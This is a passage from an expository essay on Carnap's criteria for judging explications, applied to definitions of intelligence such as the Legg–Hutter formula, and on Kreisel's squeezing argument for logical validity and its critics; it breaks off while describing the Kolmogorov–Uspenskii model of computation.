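Carnap called a concept fruitful if it is "useful for the formulation of many universal statements". These are laws for an empirical concept and theorems for a logical one. Turing's definition of computability is fruitful as a logical concept because it made his proof about Hilbert's decision problem possible. Someone judging a definition can ask what general statements people can make or prove with it that they could not with the old concept.

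The answer depends partly on what kind of concept the definition introduces. Carnap distinguished classificatory concepts, such as "warm", which sort things into classes; comparative concepts, such as "warmer than", which put them in order; and quantitative concepts, such as "temperature", which assign them numbers. Suppose someone heats air in a cylinder with a freely moving piston, so that the pressure stays constant.

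| Kind of concept | Example | What someone can say about the air |
|---|---|---|
| Classificatory | Warm | Air takes up more room when warm than when cold. |
| Comparative | Warmer than | The warmer the air is, the more room it takes up. |
| Quantitative | Temperature | The volume is proportional to the temperature above absolute zero. |

The first statement doesn't cover two samples that are both warm. The second does, but it doesn't specify how much their volumes differ. The third can be used to calculate that heating the air from 300 to 330 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) increases its volume by 10%.

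Someone who has the concept of temperature can define "warmer than" as "has a higher temperature than" and "warm" as "above a certain temperature". The reverse is impossible, because sorting objects into warm and cold does not put the warm ones in order. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap pointed out that many scientific concepts developed through these stages. He thought quantitative concepts were generally the most fruitful and classificatory ones the least.

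### Why more precision can reduce fruitfulness

Carnap described one exception, from psychology. Researchers had defined a quantity by specifying exactly which tests would measure it. They expected to find laws connecting the results with other quantities, but found none, and the concept was eventually "discarded as not fruitful". The typical sign of such a failure is that people can measure something precisely but learn nothing about anything else from the measurements.

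Making a concept more precise can also make a law that uses it apply to fewer cases. For example, warm milk spoils faster than cold milk. If someone redefines "warm" as "between 30.0 and 30.1 degrees Celsius", the generalisation is still true, but it covers hardly any milk.

Numbers can also suggest comparisons that have no basis. On Mohs's hardness scale, topaz is 8, corundum is 9 and diamond is 10. The numbers record only which minerals scratch which, and by other measures of hardness the step from corundum to diamond is much larger than the step from topaz to corundum. The scale therefore can't support a law about what each extra point of hardness adds. The comparative concept "harder than" already contains everything useful in the scale.

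Finally, a quantity may be well defined but too difficult to measure. Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as the total electrical activity in a brain over some period, which current technology could hardly test.

Fruitfulness is the hardest criterion to apply to a new definition, because the laws it supports may take decades to find. A judge can check sooner whether the definition does a specific job. Brun mentions that Carnap wanted a definition of necessary truth that he could use to define other concepts, such as entailment. Carnap could test this by trying to write those definitions. Brun also counts theoretical benefits that Carnap's "universal statements" leave out or only hint at, such as explaining more, predicting new phenomena and helping with practical decisions.

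### Simplicity

Carnap considered simplicity "only of secondary importance". Scientists use many complicated concepts that work very well, and he thought simplicity mattered only when choosing between concepts that seemed about equally fruitful. He measured it first by the form of the definition and then by the form of the laws in which the concept appears.

Temperature scales show why the laws matter. Let V₀ be the volume of some gas at 0°C. At constant pressure, its volume at other temperatures is approximately:

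- V₀ × (1 + t/273.15), where t is the temperature in degrees Celsius
- V₀ × T/273.15, where T is the temperature in kelvin

The Celsius and Kelvin scales are equally exact, and converting between them only requires adding or subtracting 273.15, so every law stated in one has a counterpart in the other. Simplicity can therefore decide between them. A physicist studying gases has reason to prefer kelvin, because doubling the temperature in kelvin doubles a gas's volume at constant pressure, but this doesn't matter to someone who wants to know whether the roads will freeze.

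When two candidate definitions do about equally well on the other criteria, a judge can check whether either contains a condition that could be removed without changing how any case is classified or any law. Such a condition is a sign of failure. The astronomers' definition of a planet is longer because it requires a planet to have cleared its neighbourhood, but the extra length is justified because Ceres would otherwise be a planet.

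### When similarity and fruitfulness conflict

A replacement has to be similar enough to the old concept to count as a replacement for it, but it also has to offer something the old concept did not. Brun says these two aims typically conflict. The conflict resembles a puzzle that the philosopher C. H. Langford raised in 1942, now known as the paradox of analysis. An analysis that gives us exactly the same concept seems to tell us nothing new, but one that gives us a different concept is incorrect. Carnap avoided the paradox by requiring only that the new concept be similar to the old one.

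Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing a concept, as Carnap did, changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap replied that the imprecision of ordinary language often creates the problem. Popper's puzzle about the die supports this reply, because the puzzle disappeared once Carnap separated the two meanings of "confirm". The reply is weaker when people care about the old concept for its own sake. Someone who wants to know whether they were really to blame for an accident, for example, will not be satisfied with a more convenient concept of blame.

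If the Church–Turing thesis is true, Turing's definition shows that a definition can be fruitful without departing from the concept it replaces. In that case it applies to exactly the functions that people can calculate by rule, and it is still one of the most fruitful definitions in mathematics. Its advantage is that mathematicians can use its exact rules in proofs. Similarity to the old concept and fruitfulness conflict when the things that concept groups together have little in common, as with the animals that live in water.

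When the criteria really conflict, one answer is to decide by purpose. Brun argues that we can say how much each theoretical benefit matters, and how much similarity it is worth giving up, only within a specific project. Zoologists can therefore exclude whales from their concept of fish while fishmongers keep the old one. This approach works less well when people adopt a definition for one purpose and then rely on it for another.

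Another answer, from Nelson Goodman, is to judge whole systems of concepts. Suppose a geometer defines a point as a pair of intersecting lines. "To the left of" must then be a relation between pairs of lines, and "to the right of" must be its exact reverse. Each definition restricts the ones that follow, so trouble with "left" may force the geometer to change the definition of a point. Judging that definition by itself would not reveal the problem.

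Goodman also described how we can use general rules and particular judgements to correct each other, a method that John Rawls later named reflective equilibrium. We give up a rule if it has a consequence we cannot accept, and a judgement if it conflicts with a rule we are not prepared to lose. Brun illustrates such a conflict with a rule of classical logic: from "if A then C", infer "if A and B then C". If we accept "If I put sugar in this cup of tea, it will taste fine", the rule lets us infer that the tea will taste fine with sugar and diesel oil.

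We could accept this inference, reject the rule, or keep the rule for the logician's "if" and say that the everyday "if" means something else. The last option is attractive because mathematicians need the rule, but logic will then need a second concept to cover ordinary conditionals. The choice affects the concept of a valid argument, the concept of a conditional and the way we translate English into symbols, so we can't choose sensibly by considering only one of them.

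Brun combines Goodman's method with Carnap's criteria because a system in which rules and judgements agree might still be useless, or might no longer resemble the concepts people started from. This improves on judging definitions one by one, but we still have to weigh one benefit against another. Goodman assumed that we hold some rules and judgements more firmly than others, without explaining what this firmness is or how to compare it. He also accepted that the process can lead to different systems.

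### Whether the criteria can rank two definitions

Carnap's criteria can rank two candidate definitions in a few situations. A definition that leads to contradictions is worse than any adequate one. A definition that is at least as good as its rival on every criterion, and better on one, is better overall. If two definitions are about equal in similarity, exactness and fruitfulness, the simpler one is better.

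When each of two definitions does better on a different criterion, the criteria alone don't rank them. Scoring the definitions does not help much, because the winner can depend on how the criteria are weighted. Suppose definition A gets 8 for similarity and 4 for fruitfulness, while B gets 5 and 8. If the two criteria count equally, B wins by 13 to 12. If similarity counts double, A wins by 20 to 18. The purpose of the definition sometimes settles which weighting is right, but the scores cannot.

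This fits Carnap's general view, on which an explicandum has no single correct explicatum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a related point by the philosopher Howard Stein, that people have to use a language belonging to neither of two explicata when they ask which is better. We cannot decide whether to adopt a definition from the rules that come with it, because those rules cover only how to use it.

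### Scoring definitions of machine intelligence

Chen applies all four criteria to definitions of intelligence, with the stated aim of comparing people and AI systems fairly. For fruitfulness, Chen mainly asks whether a definition lets researchers test for intelligence and whether the results reflect real-world performance. These are reasonable early signs of fruitfulness, although a definition can support a good test without yet having led to any laws. The table summarises Chen's verdicts on six existing definitions.

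| Intelligence as | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ test score | Too narrow: excludes infants and animals | Generally good | High for people, doubtful for AI | Poor: many subtests and weightings |
| Solving complex problems | Mixed: also rewards physical ability | Poor: "complex" is unclear | Doubtful for very able subjects | Very good |
| Maximising reward | Poor: favours short-sighted behaviour | Mixed: "reward" differs between people and AI | Useful in AI, but hard to compare with people | Very good |
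| Adapting to environments | Too broad: may include bacteria | Can be high | Limited: nobody can test every environment | Very good |
| Learning efficiency | Poor: would rank children above adults | Mixed: "learning" has several forms | Satisfactory | Weaker: assumes unlimited data and computing |
| Predicting accurately | Incomplete: leaves out acting on predictions | Mixed: people and AI predict differently | High | Very good |

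The first row shows that a concept can be fruitful in one domain and not in another. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and IQ correlates with school achievement. Chen cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.43 between intelligence and complex problem-solving. These regularities make IQ useful to psychologists. But engineers have built AI systems specifically for IQ-test problems, and a system's training data may also have included similar questions. A high score from an AI system therefore need not come with the other abilities it would indicate in a person.

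Chen concludes that none of the six definitions is good enough, and proposes that an intelligent agent both predicts accurately what will happen and gains something by acting on its predictions. By this definition, someone who foresees rain and takes an umbrella shows more intelligence than someone who foresees it and gets wet. Chen judges that this definition does better than the plain prediction definition on similarity, exactness and fruitfulness, and is only slightly less simple. If so, it would be the better definition by Carnap's criteria, because simplicity should not outweigh the other three.

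Chen argues convincingly that the new definition improves similarity, but not that it improves exactness. The argument for greater exactness is that the definition is closer to how people actually predict, which is a point about similarity. The definition also introduces the word "benefit", which is hard to apply. Chen acknowledges that observers who disagree about whether licking a wound helps an animal will also disagree about whether the behaviour is intelligent, but replies that the ordinary concept of intelligence is partly subjective too. This reply again defends the definition's similarity and gives up some exactness to do so.

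The problem is worse for machines. Chen holds that the AI agents now in wide commercial use are not intelligent, because they lack either the ability to make predictions unprompted or the ability to benefit from them. But Chen also counts a person who works hard for their family as benefiting, because the person values the family's welfare. Suppose an AI agent works out which plan will succeed and carries it out for its user. Two careful readers could disagree about whether the agent values the user's gain, and so about whether it meets the definition. Chen's proposal is therefore more similar to the ordinary concept than the plain prediction definition is, but it is less exact, which is a serious loss when comparing people with machines. The criteria alone do not rank one definition above the other.

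### The Legg–Hutter formula

One of the definitions that Chen discusses under adaptation comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who had collected more than 70 earlier definitions. In words, intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This leaves open how much each environment should count. In 2007 Legg and Hutter answered the question with a formula:

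Υ(π) = the sum, over every environment μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- **π** is the agent, a rule that chooses each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer program can simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
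- **K(μ)** is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment on a chosen computer, the reference machine. This has to be a universal Turing machine, which can run any program that any other Turing machine can.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit in the shortest program halves it, so simple environments count for more.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's intelligence, a number between 0 and 1.

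Suppose there are only two environments, a maze with a 2-bit program and a card game with a 5-bit program. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A has an expected reward of 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game, and agent B has the reverse. A's score is 0.9/4 + 0.1/32, or about 0.228, and B's is about 0.053.

The formula does well on similarity in one important respect, because it gives a low score to a program that can only play chess, which is one environment among infinitely many. It also gives an answer to Chen's complaint that adaptation is too broad. Bacteria may score above zero, but a quantitative concept does not have to put them in the same class as people.

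The definition's fruitfulness is mixed. Mathematicians can use it to prove theorems, for example about AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which by construction achieves the highest possible score. But no program can compute K for every environment, so researchers who want to test real agents have to use approximations. The formula is more useful than IQ to a theorist comparing all possible agents, but less useful to a psychologist looking for laws about people. It does well on simplicity, since the whole definition fits on one line.

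### The choice of reference machine

The formula does not specify the reference machine. On a different machine, the maze might need 5 bits and the card game 2, and then B would score 0.228 and A 0.053.

In many uses of K, this freedom does little harm. Any universal machine can simulate any other with a translation program, so switching machines changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits. This hardly matters when the programs are millions of bits long. But the Legg–Hutter formula gives the most weight to environments with the shortest programs, and for these a few bits can matter a great deal.

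Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 how much the choice of reference machine can matter. With a suitable machine, any agent that a computer program can implement scores as close to the maximum as one likes. An agent that is optimal for one machine can also score as close to zero as one likes on another, even though other agents do well there.

For example, suppose an agent always presses a left button, whatever it observes. We can design a reference machine on which the one-bit program "0" runs an environment that gives a reward of 1/2 for the first press of the left button, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third, and so on, but gives nothing more once the agent does anything else. Every other program consists of ten 1s followed by its code on some ordinary reference machine. The new machine is still universal because it can run everything the ordinary one could.

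The special environment has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together weigh at most 1/1024. The button-presser therefore scores at least 1/2, and no agent can score more than 1/2 + 1/1024. An agent that begins by pressing the right button scores at most 1/1024, even if it excels in all the other environments.

This result counts first against the formula's exactness. Without a named machine, two people can both apply the formula correctly and disagree completely about which of two agents is more intelligent. Naming a machine solves that problem, but then similarity depends on which machine is named, since nobody would accept a concept of intelligence that ranks the button-presser near the top. Requiring a simple or natural machine would exclude the one described here. But measuring simplicity by the length of a machine's description requires choosing a reference language first, because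 the length depends on the language used.

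## Building a squeezing argument: Kreisel on logical validity

Carnap's criteria can show that one definition is a better replacement than another, but not that it has exactly the same extension as the informal concept. A squeezing argument can show this, if its premises are true. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, sets out the form in general terms:

1. Whatever falls under the narrow concept falls under the informal concept.
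2. Whatever falls under the informal concept falls under the wide concept.
3. Whatever falls under the wide concept falls under the narrow concept.
4. So all three concepts are coextensive.

The narrow and wide concepts are both formal. Lines 1 and 2 are bridging premises, so they need an argument from what the informal concept means. Line 3 contains only formal concepts, so it may have a mathematical proof. If it does, everything that falls under the informal concept also falls under the narrow one, because line 2 puts it under the wide concept and line 3 then puts it under the narrow one.

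Smith uses "tall" to show why the first two lines prove little by themselves. Every man over seven feet is tall, and every tall man is over five feet. These are good bridging premises even though "tall" is vague. But line 3 would have to be that every man over five feet is over seven feet, which is false, so we still don't know whether a man of five foot ten is tall.

Moving the limits closer doesn't help, because the premises become more doubtful as the gap shrinks. If both limits were six feet, line 3 would be trivially true, but lines 1 and 2 would only amount to the assertion that tall men are the ones over six feet. A squeezing argument is informative only if each bridging premise is convincing by itself and it takes a theorem to show that the narrow and wide concepts coincide.

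### Derivations, structures and countermodels

Kreisel's best-known squeezing argument concerns logical validity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* explains the ordinary idea that one sentence follows from others if, by logic alone, it must be true when they all are. Logicians can make this idea exact either by giving rules for deriving sentences from other sentences, or by saying how the words may be interpreted and asking whether the conclusion is true on every interpretation that makes the premises true.

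Both are easiest to explain for a first-order language. Its logical words, such as "not", "and", "if", "all" and "some", have fixed meanings, while the meanings of its names and predicates, such as "Bea" and "loves", can vary. "All" and "some" range only over individual things. In a second-order language, they can also range over properties or sets of things.

A derivation is a finite series of steps, each allowed by a fixed list of rules. Anyone can check one without knowing what the names and predicates mean.

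A structure supplies those meanings. It has a domain, a non-empty collection of things that "all" and "some" range over. It assigns each name a thing in the domain, and assigns a predicate such as "loves" a set of pairs in which the first member loves the second. A countermodel to an argument is a structure in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

Consider the argument "Someone is loved by everyone, so everyone loves someone". In English, a derivation goes like this:

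1. Suppose that everyone loves a certain person, and call that person Bea.
2. Pick anyone at all, and call them Alf. Since everyone loves Bea, Alf loves Bea.
3. So Alf loves someone.
4. The reasoning did not depend on who Alf was, so everyone loves someone.

The converse argument, "Everyone loves someone, so someone is loved by everyone", has a countermodel whose domain is the natural numbers, with "loves" meaning "is less than". The premise is true because every number is less than the next one. The conclusion is false because it requires a number that every number is less than, and no number is less than itself.

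We can show that a conclusion follows by the rules by giving a single derivation, and that an argument is not valid by giving a single countermodel. But a failed search for a derivation may only mean that we haven't looked long enough, and we could never check every structure to make sure that there is no countermodel.

### Kreisel's three premises

Kreisel stated his argument for single sentences, but it also covers arguments with finitely many premises, because such an argument is valid exactly when the sentence "if the premises, then the conclusion" is valid. He used three predicates of sentences.

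| Predicate | When it applies to a sentence | Role in the squeeze |
|---|---|---|
| D | The sentence has a derivation from no premises | Narrow concept |
| Val | The sentence is logically valid, or true in all structures | Informal concept |
| V | The sentence is true in every structure whose domain is a set | Wide concept |

Val and V look almost the same, but V leaves out the structure that contains every set, because standard set theory has no set of all sets. A sentence could be true in every structure with a set as its domain and yet false of the sets as a whole, in which case V would overgenerate. This is hard to rule out directly, because nobody has a list of all the structures that Val covers.

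The premise that every derivable sentence is valid takes us from D to Val. Logicians usually justify it by checking that each axiom is valid and that each rule preserves validity, so the last line of any derivation must be valid too. According to Dean and Kurokawa, Kreisel sometimes treated this premise as an axiom and sometimes derived it from such facts about the rules.

Kreisel also argued from history that logicians had a concept of validity before they had a formal definition of it. When Gottlob Frege published his rules of logic in 1879, logicians had forgotten Bernard Bolzano's earlier definition of consequence, and Tarski had yet to rediscover it, but they could still recognise that Frege's rules were valid. This is good evidence that Val was meaningful, but it doesn't show that everyone's concept of validity fits the classical rules. Intuitionists, for example, think that a mathematical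 statement is true only if someone can construct a proof of it, and they reject the rule that "A or not A" always holds. Kreisel accepted that they have a different concept of validity, which needs its own analysis.

In 1994 the philosopher Stephen Read generalised this point. Anyone who trusts a set of rules and has a suitable completeness theorem for them can run Kreisel's argument with those rules instead. The squeeze can therefore show people who already trust the classical rules that V has the right extension, but it can't persuade an intuitionist to adopt classical logic.

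The other bridging premise, from Val to V, needs less argument. Structures whose domains are sets are still structures, so a sentence true in all structures is true in these. Kreisel wrote that one accepts this premise "the moment one takes it for granted that logic applies to mathematical structures".

As with "tall", these two premises alone could leave some cases undecided. A sentence might be true in every structure with a set as its domain but have no derivation, and we would not know whether it was valid. Gödel ruled this out in his 1929 dissertation by proving the completeness theorem, which states that every first-order sentence to which V applies has a derivation.

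The theorem also deals indirectly with the worry about the structure of all sets. Suppose a sentence is true in every structure whose domain is a set. By Gödel's theorem it has a derivation, so by the premise about the rules it is valid. It must therefore be true in every structure, including any too big to be sets, and we don't have to decide which structures those are.

### What the completeness theorem needs

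We can prove the theorem by showing that any sentence S without a derivation has a countermodel. Since S has no derivation, assuming "not S" does not lead to a contradiction. We list all the sentences of the language and, starting from "not S", add each sentence or its negation in turn. The possible choices form a tree. At each level, we cut off any branch whose choices lead to a contradiction by a derivation no longer than the branch. Some branch always remains, because "not S" is consistent.

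For each sentence, an infinite path through this tree contains either that sentence or its negation, without contradiction. If logicians also ensure that "something is F" always comes with a particular example, they can use the path to build a structure in which "not S" is true. This structure is the countermodel to S.

The proof assumes that the infinite tree has an infinite path. This follows from weak König's lemma, the principle that any infinite tree of finite sequences of 0s and 1s has an infinite path. Eastaugh (2026), in *From foundations to applications*, explains that the completeness theorem and weak König's lemma are equivalent, given a weak background theory whose axioms guarantee only that the computable sets exist. Adding Kreisel's mathematical premise to that theory is therefore equivalent to adding the lemma.

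This is a small addition, because weak König's lemma doesn't let us prove any statement purely about natural numbers that the background theory couldn't already prove. But some infinite trees that a computer can generate have no computable infinite path, so someone who believes only in computable sets must reject the lemma, and the completeness theorem with it. Eastaugh concludes that anyone who accepts Kreisel's argument must accept that non-computable sets exist. Most mathematicians already do, but the commitment is easy to miss in an argument about the meaning of "valid".

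### How many countermodels are enough

The countermodel in this proof can always have the natural numbers as its domain. This allows the version of the squeeze that Smith gives, which has a weaker bridging premise. Its wide concept is "has no countermodel in the natural numbers", and we only have to agree that an argument with such a countermodel is not valid. Someone unsure which huge infinite sets exist can still agree to that. Kreisel thought that Gödel had in effect reasoned this way in 1929, before anyone had published the modern definition of V.

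If the language has "is identical to" as a logical word, we must allow the domain to be any non-empty set of natural numbers. Otherwise "there are at least two things" would have no countermodel, although it is not derivable.

Mathematicians have found out how far they can restrict the countermodels before the theorem fails. Dean and Kurokawa recount most of these results.

| Where we look for countermodels | Does every underivable sentence have one there? |
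|---|---|
| All structures whose domain is a set | Yes |
| Structures on the natural numbers | Yes |
| Structures on the natural numbers that formulas of arithmetic can define | Yes |
| Those in which a computer can settle each fact after finitely many changes of mind | Yes |
| Those in which a computer can decide each fact outright | No |
| Structures with finitely many things | No |

The third result is due to Paul Bernays, who published it with Hilbert in 1939, and the fourth dates from the early 1950s. In the fourth kind of structure, a computer gives an answer to whether, say, 5 "loves" 7, and may later change it. The answer eventually stops changing, but there may be no way to compute when that has happened.

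The last row is a good example of a squeeze that fails. Consider this argument:

- Everyone is younger than someone.
- If one person is younger than a second, and the second is younger than a third, then the first is younger than the third.
- So someone is younger than themselves.

The argument has no finite countermodel. If you start with any member of a finite domain and keep moving to someone the current member is younger than, you must eventually return to somebody you have already visited. The second premise then makes that person younger than themselves. But the argument has a countermodel in the natural numbers, again with "is younger than" meaning "is less than", so the conclusion can't be derived.

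"Has no finite countermodel" still meets the condition for a wide concept, since a valid argument has no countermodels of any size. Both bridging premises are true, but the squeeze fails because line 3 is false. Someone who considered only small examples might miss this.

### Squeezing as a kind of informal rigour

Kreisel took the argument about validity as the model for informal rigour, which he distinguished from formal rigour. Formal rigour consists of stating rules and checking that a derivation follows them, but it can't determine which rules to choose. Informal rigour is meant to help with that choice, and it requires us to leave out any doubtful properties of the intuitive concept.

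Kreisel never defined the method exactly, so Dean and Kurokawa reconstruct it from his examples. In their version, we begin with a concept in common use and the principles already accepted about it. We then reflect informally on the concept to look for further principles, which may relate it to other common concepts, to precise mathematical concepts or to a new concept. Finally, we add the axioms of a suitable mathematical theory and try to derive an answer to the original question.

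That question may be whether a claim is true, as when Kreisel argued that there is a fact about how many real numbers there are. Or we may want a precise definition that is coextensive with the common concept. A squeezing argument can give us one using two bridging principles and a theorem, without needing a new concept.

Kreisel thought that reflecting on a traditional concept would usually reveal some unexpected ambiguities, but that people were too quick to conclude the ambiguities would never end. In his experience, a few basic distinctions were often enough to get a decisive result. That optimism is reasonable for validity in mathematics, where the completeness theorem was available, but a clear distinction doesn't guarantee that there is a theorem to go with it.

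Dean and Kurokawa also formalize the validity argument. They take a theory of numbers and sets of numbers that includes weak König's lemma, add an undefined predicate for Val, and adopt the two bridging premises as axioms. The extended theory proves that Val and V apply to the same first-order sentences. It proves nothing new about numbers or sets, so it is consistent if the original theory is. Because the derivation is short and the theorem is secure, a sceptic has to reject one of the axioms about Val or say that Val is not the concept they are interested in.

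### Which concept of validity is between the two

The philosopher Hartry Field, who seems to have introduced the name "squeezing argument" in 1989, takes the concept in the middle to be the intuitive notion of validity. On his reading, Kreisel's argument shows that this notion is coextensive with truth in all set-theoretic models. Smith objects that there is no single intuitive notion for the argument to be about. Two examples show how different strands of the ordinary idea conflict with the two bridging premises:

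- **"It is raining and it is not raining, so Paris is in Spain."** The classical rules allow this, because they let us derive anything from a contradiction. People who think that premises must be relevant to the conclusion will say the argument is invalid. On their view, a derivable argument need not be valid.
- **"The cup contains some water, so it contains some H2O molecules."** If water could not have been anything but H2O, the premise can't be true without the conclusion. Someone might therefore call the argument valid. But it has countermodels, since a structure can give "water" and "H2O" different meanings, so on this view a valid argument can have countermodels.

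Smith therefore distinguishes three levels:

1. We start with a jumble of ideas about what follows from what.
2. We sharpen these informally in one direction. A valid argument becomes one that never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, whatever things there are and whatever the names and predicates apply to.
3. We have formal concepts, such as derivability and truth in all set-theoretic models.

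Moving to the second level settles both examples. The argument about Paris is valid because a contradiction is never true, and the argument about the cup is invalid because "water" is not a logical word. These are choices, and a logician who cares about relevance could refine the same jumble of ideas differently. The second level is still informal. It leaves open, for instance, how large a domain can be and whether some domains are too big to be sets. Kreisel's argument applies at this level and shows that the concept has a definite extension even if we leave such questions unanswered.

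This account of what the argument proves is persuasive, but it is less certain that Kreisel meant it. Smith points out that Kreisel explained "intuitively valid" as "true in all structures", which already belongs to the second level. Dean and Kurokawa find that in two other presentations Kreisel left Val undefined and relied on the concept of validity implicit in mathematical practice. They also doubt that he wanted to explain Val by contrasting sets with collections too big to be sets. Mathematicians began to draw that distinction only around 1900, and he was interested in a concept they had been using since at least the mid-nineteenth century.

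On this reading, the concept was sharpened mainly by working mathematicians, well before any logician tried to define it. Kreisel denied that establishing the connection with V and D "mean[s] that *Val* was vague before". Field's description is then fair if "intuitive" means intuitive to classical mathematicians, but wrong if it means intuitive to anyone who has ever argued, because the Paris example would then be a serious objection to the premise about the rules.

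Owen Griffiths reaches a similar conclusion in *Formal and informal consequence* (2014). He argues that later writers have used the squeeze for more than Kreisel intended, and that we should instead see the model-theoretic definition, V, as an explication of our intuitions about consequence. His view fits the move from Smith's first level to the second, where we have to choose which intuitions to keep and can use Carnap's criteria to judge the choice, but it fits the move from the second level to the third less well. Once we have decided that validity means truth in all structures, we no longer have a choice of extension, because any definition whose extension differs from V's would be wrong.

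### Whether truth in all structures guarantees anything

John Etchemendy criticised the model-theoretic definition in *The Concept of Logical Consequence* (1990). Suppose an argument form happens never to lead from true premises to a false conclusion, but we can discover this only by checking its instances one by one. We could not learn a conclusion from the premises, because checking that instance would require already knowing whether the conclusion was true. Etchemendy says such an argument would not be logically valid. Truth in all structures might be a brute fact of this kind.

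Etchemendy accepts that a version of the squeeze rules out overgeneration in first-order logic. Whatever is true in all set-theoretic models is derivable, and whatever is derivable is valid in his sense. The completeness theorem also partially answers his deeper complaint. If a first-order sentence is true in all structures, it has a finite derivation, so a person can confirm its truth by following the derivation instead of checking every structure. The theorem therefore ensures that V never counts a first-order argument as valid by accident, though it doesn't make V a good explanation of why arguments are valid.

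That answer depends on whether enough things exist to form countermodels. If the world and mathematics together contained only finitely many things, the argument about people's ages would have no countermodel, and V would count it as valid. Etchemendy noticed this dependence. The table of countermodels shows that the natural numbers, with a modest class of relations on them, are enough. Someone who denies that there are infinitely many things of any kind can still reject Kreisel's mathematical premise.

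Etchemendy also thinks the definition can undergenerate. The argument "0 is F, 1 is F, 2 is F, and so on for every numeral, so every natural number is F" has infinitely many premises, and many people find it obviously valid. But any derivation is finite, so it can use only finitely many of the premises, and these never guarantee that the next number is F. The argument also has countermodels, because a structure may apply "natural number" to something that no numeral names.

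Paseau and Griffiths (2021) argue that the correct foundational logic is not compact, meaning that a conclusion can follow from infinitely many premises without following from any finite number of them. If they are right, the correct foundational logic can't be first-order logic, or any other logic whose rules are both sound and complete.

The best reply for Kreisel is that "natural number" and the numerals are not logical words, so the argument about F does not preserve truth in all structures and is not valid in his sense. On this reply, the squeeze still shows that V is the right definition of validity for first-order sentences, but only if we let the meanings of all their names and predicates vary. It gives no reason to think that every valid argument can be expressed in this way.

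Field raises a different difficulty about the premise that every derivable sentence is valid. He argues that neither the squeeze nor the standard proof that the rules are sound gives us a non-circular reason to believe that derivable sentences are true. The standard proof covers truth in structures whose domains are sets, but the intended domain of a sentence about all sets is not itself a set.

Kreisel had already found a partial answer to this problem. Standard set theory proves a reflection principle: if a sentence is true of all the sets, it is also true in some structure whose domain is a set. So if a sentence is false of all the sets, its negation is true in some such structure, and the sentence is not true in every such structure. This shows, for each sentence of set theory separately, that if V applies to it, it is true. Since the rules are sound for V, derivable sentences of set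 theory are true as well.

But a consistent theory of this strength with only finitely many axioms cannot prove this about all of its own sentences. Let A be the conjunction of the axioms. If the theory could prove "if not-A is derivable, then not-A", it could also prove that not-A is not derivable, since it proves A. That would be a proof of its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. So we can support the premise about the rules mathematically in many cases, but we can't replace it entirely with a theorem of the theory we are reasoning in.

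### Putting a formal concept in the middle

Halbach (2019), in *Formal Notes on the Substitutional Analysis of Logical Consequence*, thinks that a good analysis of validity should be obviously adequate, without needing an ingenious proof to justify it. V fails this test because showing that it matches intuitive validity requires the completeness theorem. Halbach would also find it "very worrying" if, for some fundamental reason, no formal account could capture intuitive validity.

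Halbach's alternative begins with the traditional way of refuting an argument: replacing its non-logical words with others to get true premises and a false conclusion. For example, replacing "loves" with "is a child of" in "Everyone loves someone, so someone is loved by everyone" gives "Everyone is a child of someone, so someone has everyone as a child". An argument is substitutionally valid if no such replacement refutes it. He traces this understanding of validity back at least to the fourteenth-century logician Jean Buridan.

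Halbach makes the idea exact by adding to standard set theory a primitive concept of satisfaction, which is closely related to truth, and stating axioms for it. He can then prove that derivability implies substitutional validity and vice versa. With substitutional validity in place of Val, the whole squeezing argument becomes a formal proof.

This definition also has an advantage over V for sentences about all sets. Leaving every word unchanged counts as a substitution, so a valid sentence must be true as it stands. Halbach says in *The substitutional analysis of logical consequence* (2018) that a valid argument in this sense trivially preserves truth.

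Dean and Kurokawa doubt that Kreisel would have been satisfied. He thought the match between Val and V needed a philosophical proof because it was not obvious, and Halbach's theory of satisfaction is nearly as ingenious as the completeness theorem. Requiring an adequate definition to be obviously adequate also seems too strict. We can fully understand two descriptions and still need a proof to see that they apply to the same things.

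Halbach's proof also leaves open the informal question of whether substitutional validity is what people meant by validity. The answer depends partly on which substitutions we allow. A language may have no name for the object we need in a counterexample, so Halbach lets the substituted expressions contain free variables, which can stand for any object. He had compared these variables to pronouns in ordinary counterexamples. He accepts a referee's criticism that the comparison is dubious, but maintains that the variables can serve the same purpose. A reader who disagrees can follow the formal proof and still doubt that it is about the ordinary concept.

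## Where squeezing succeeds and where a premise fails

Kreisel's argument about first-order validity works for anyone who accepts its two bridging premises, because Gödel's completeness theorem shows that everything under the wide concept also falls under the narrow one. Logicians have tried the same form of argument on computable functions, validity in second-order languages and feasible computation. Each attempt has a problem at a different point, and the repair depends on which point it is.

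### Computable functions and networks of cells

In *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*, Smith (2010) argues that the algorithmically computable functions are exactly the recursive ones. For convenience, he considers only functions that take and return a single whole number.

Before the argument can start, someone has to say what "can" means in "can be computed". It might mean by people or by machines, by actual ones or possible ones, and perhaps within a reasonable time. Smith thinks our everyday idea doesn't settle these questions, so he chooses a sharper concept that is still informal. On this concept, something can be computed if an agent with limited abilities could work it out by following an effective method, however much time and paper that took. Each step can demand only so much, and that limit is fixed, so the agent never has to get cleverer as the calculation goes on.

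The narrow concept is "recursive function", and the premise that every recursive function is computable in this sense is the half of the thesis that hardly anyone doubts. It is harder to find a wide concept. Turing's clerk works on a tape whose layout never changes, whereas people calculating on paper insert extra sheets and throw away old ones. Smith therefore uses a much looser model, which Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspenskii developed in the 1950s. A procedure fits the model if it meets these conditions:

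- It uses a finite alphabet of symbols.
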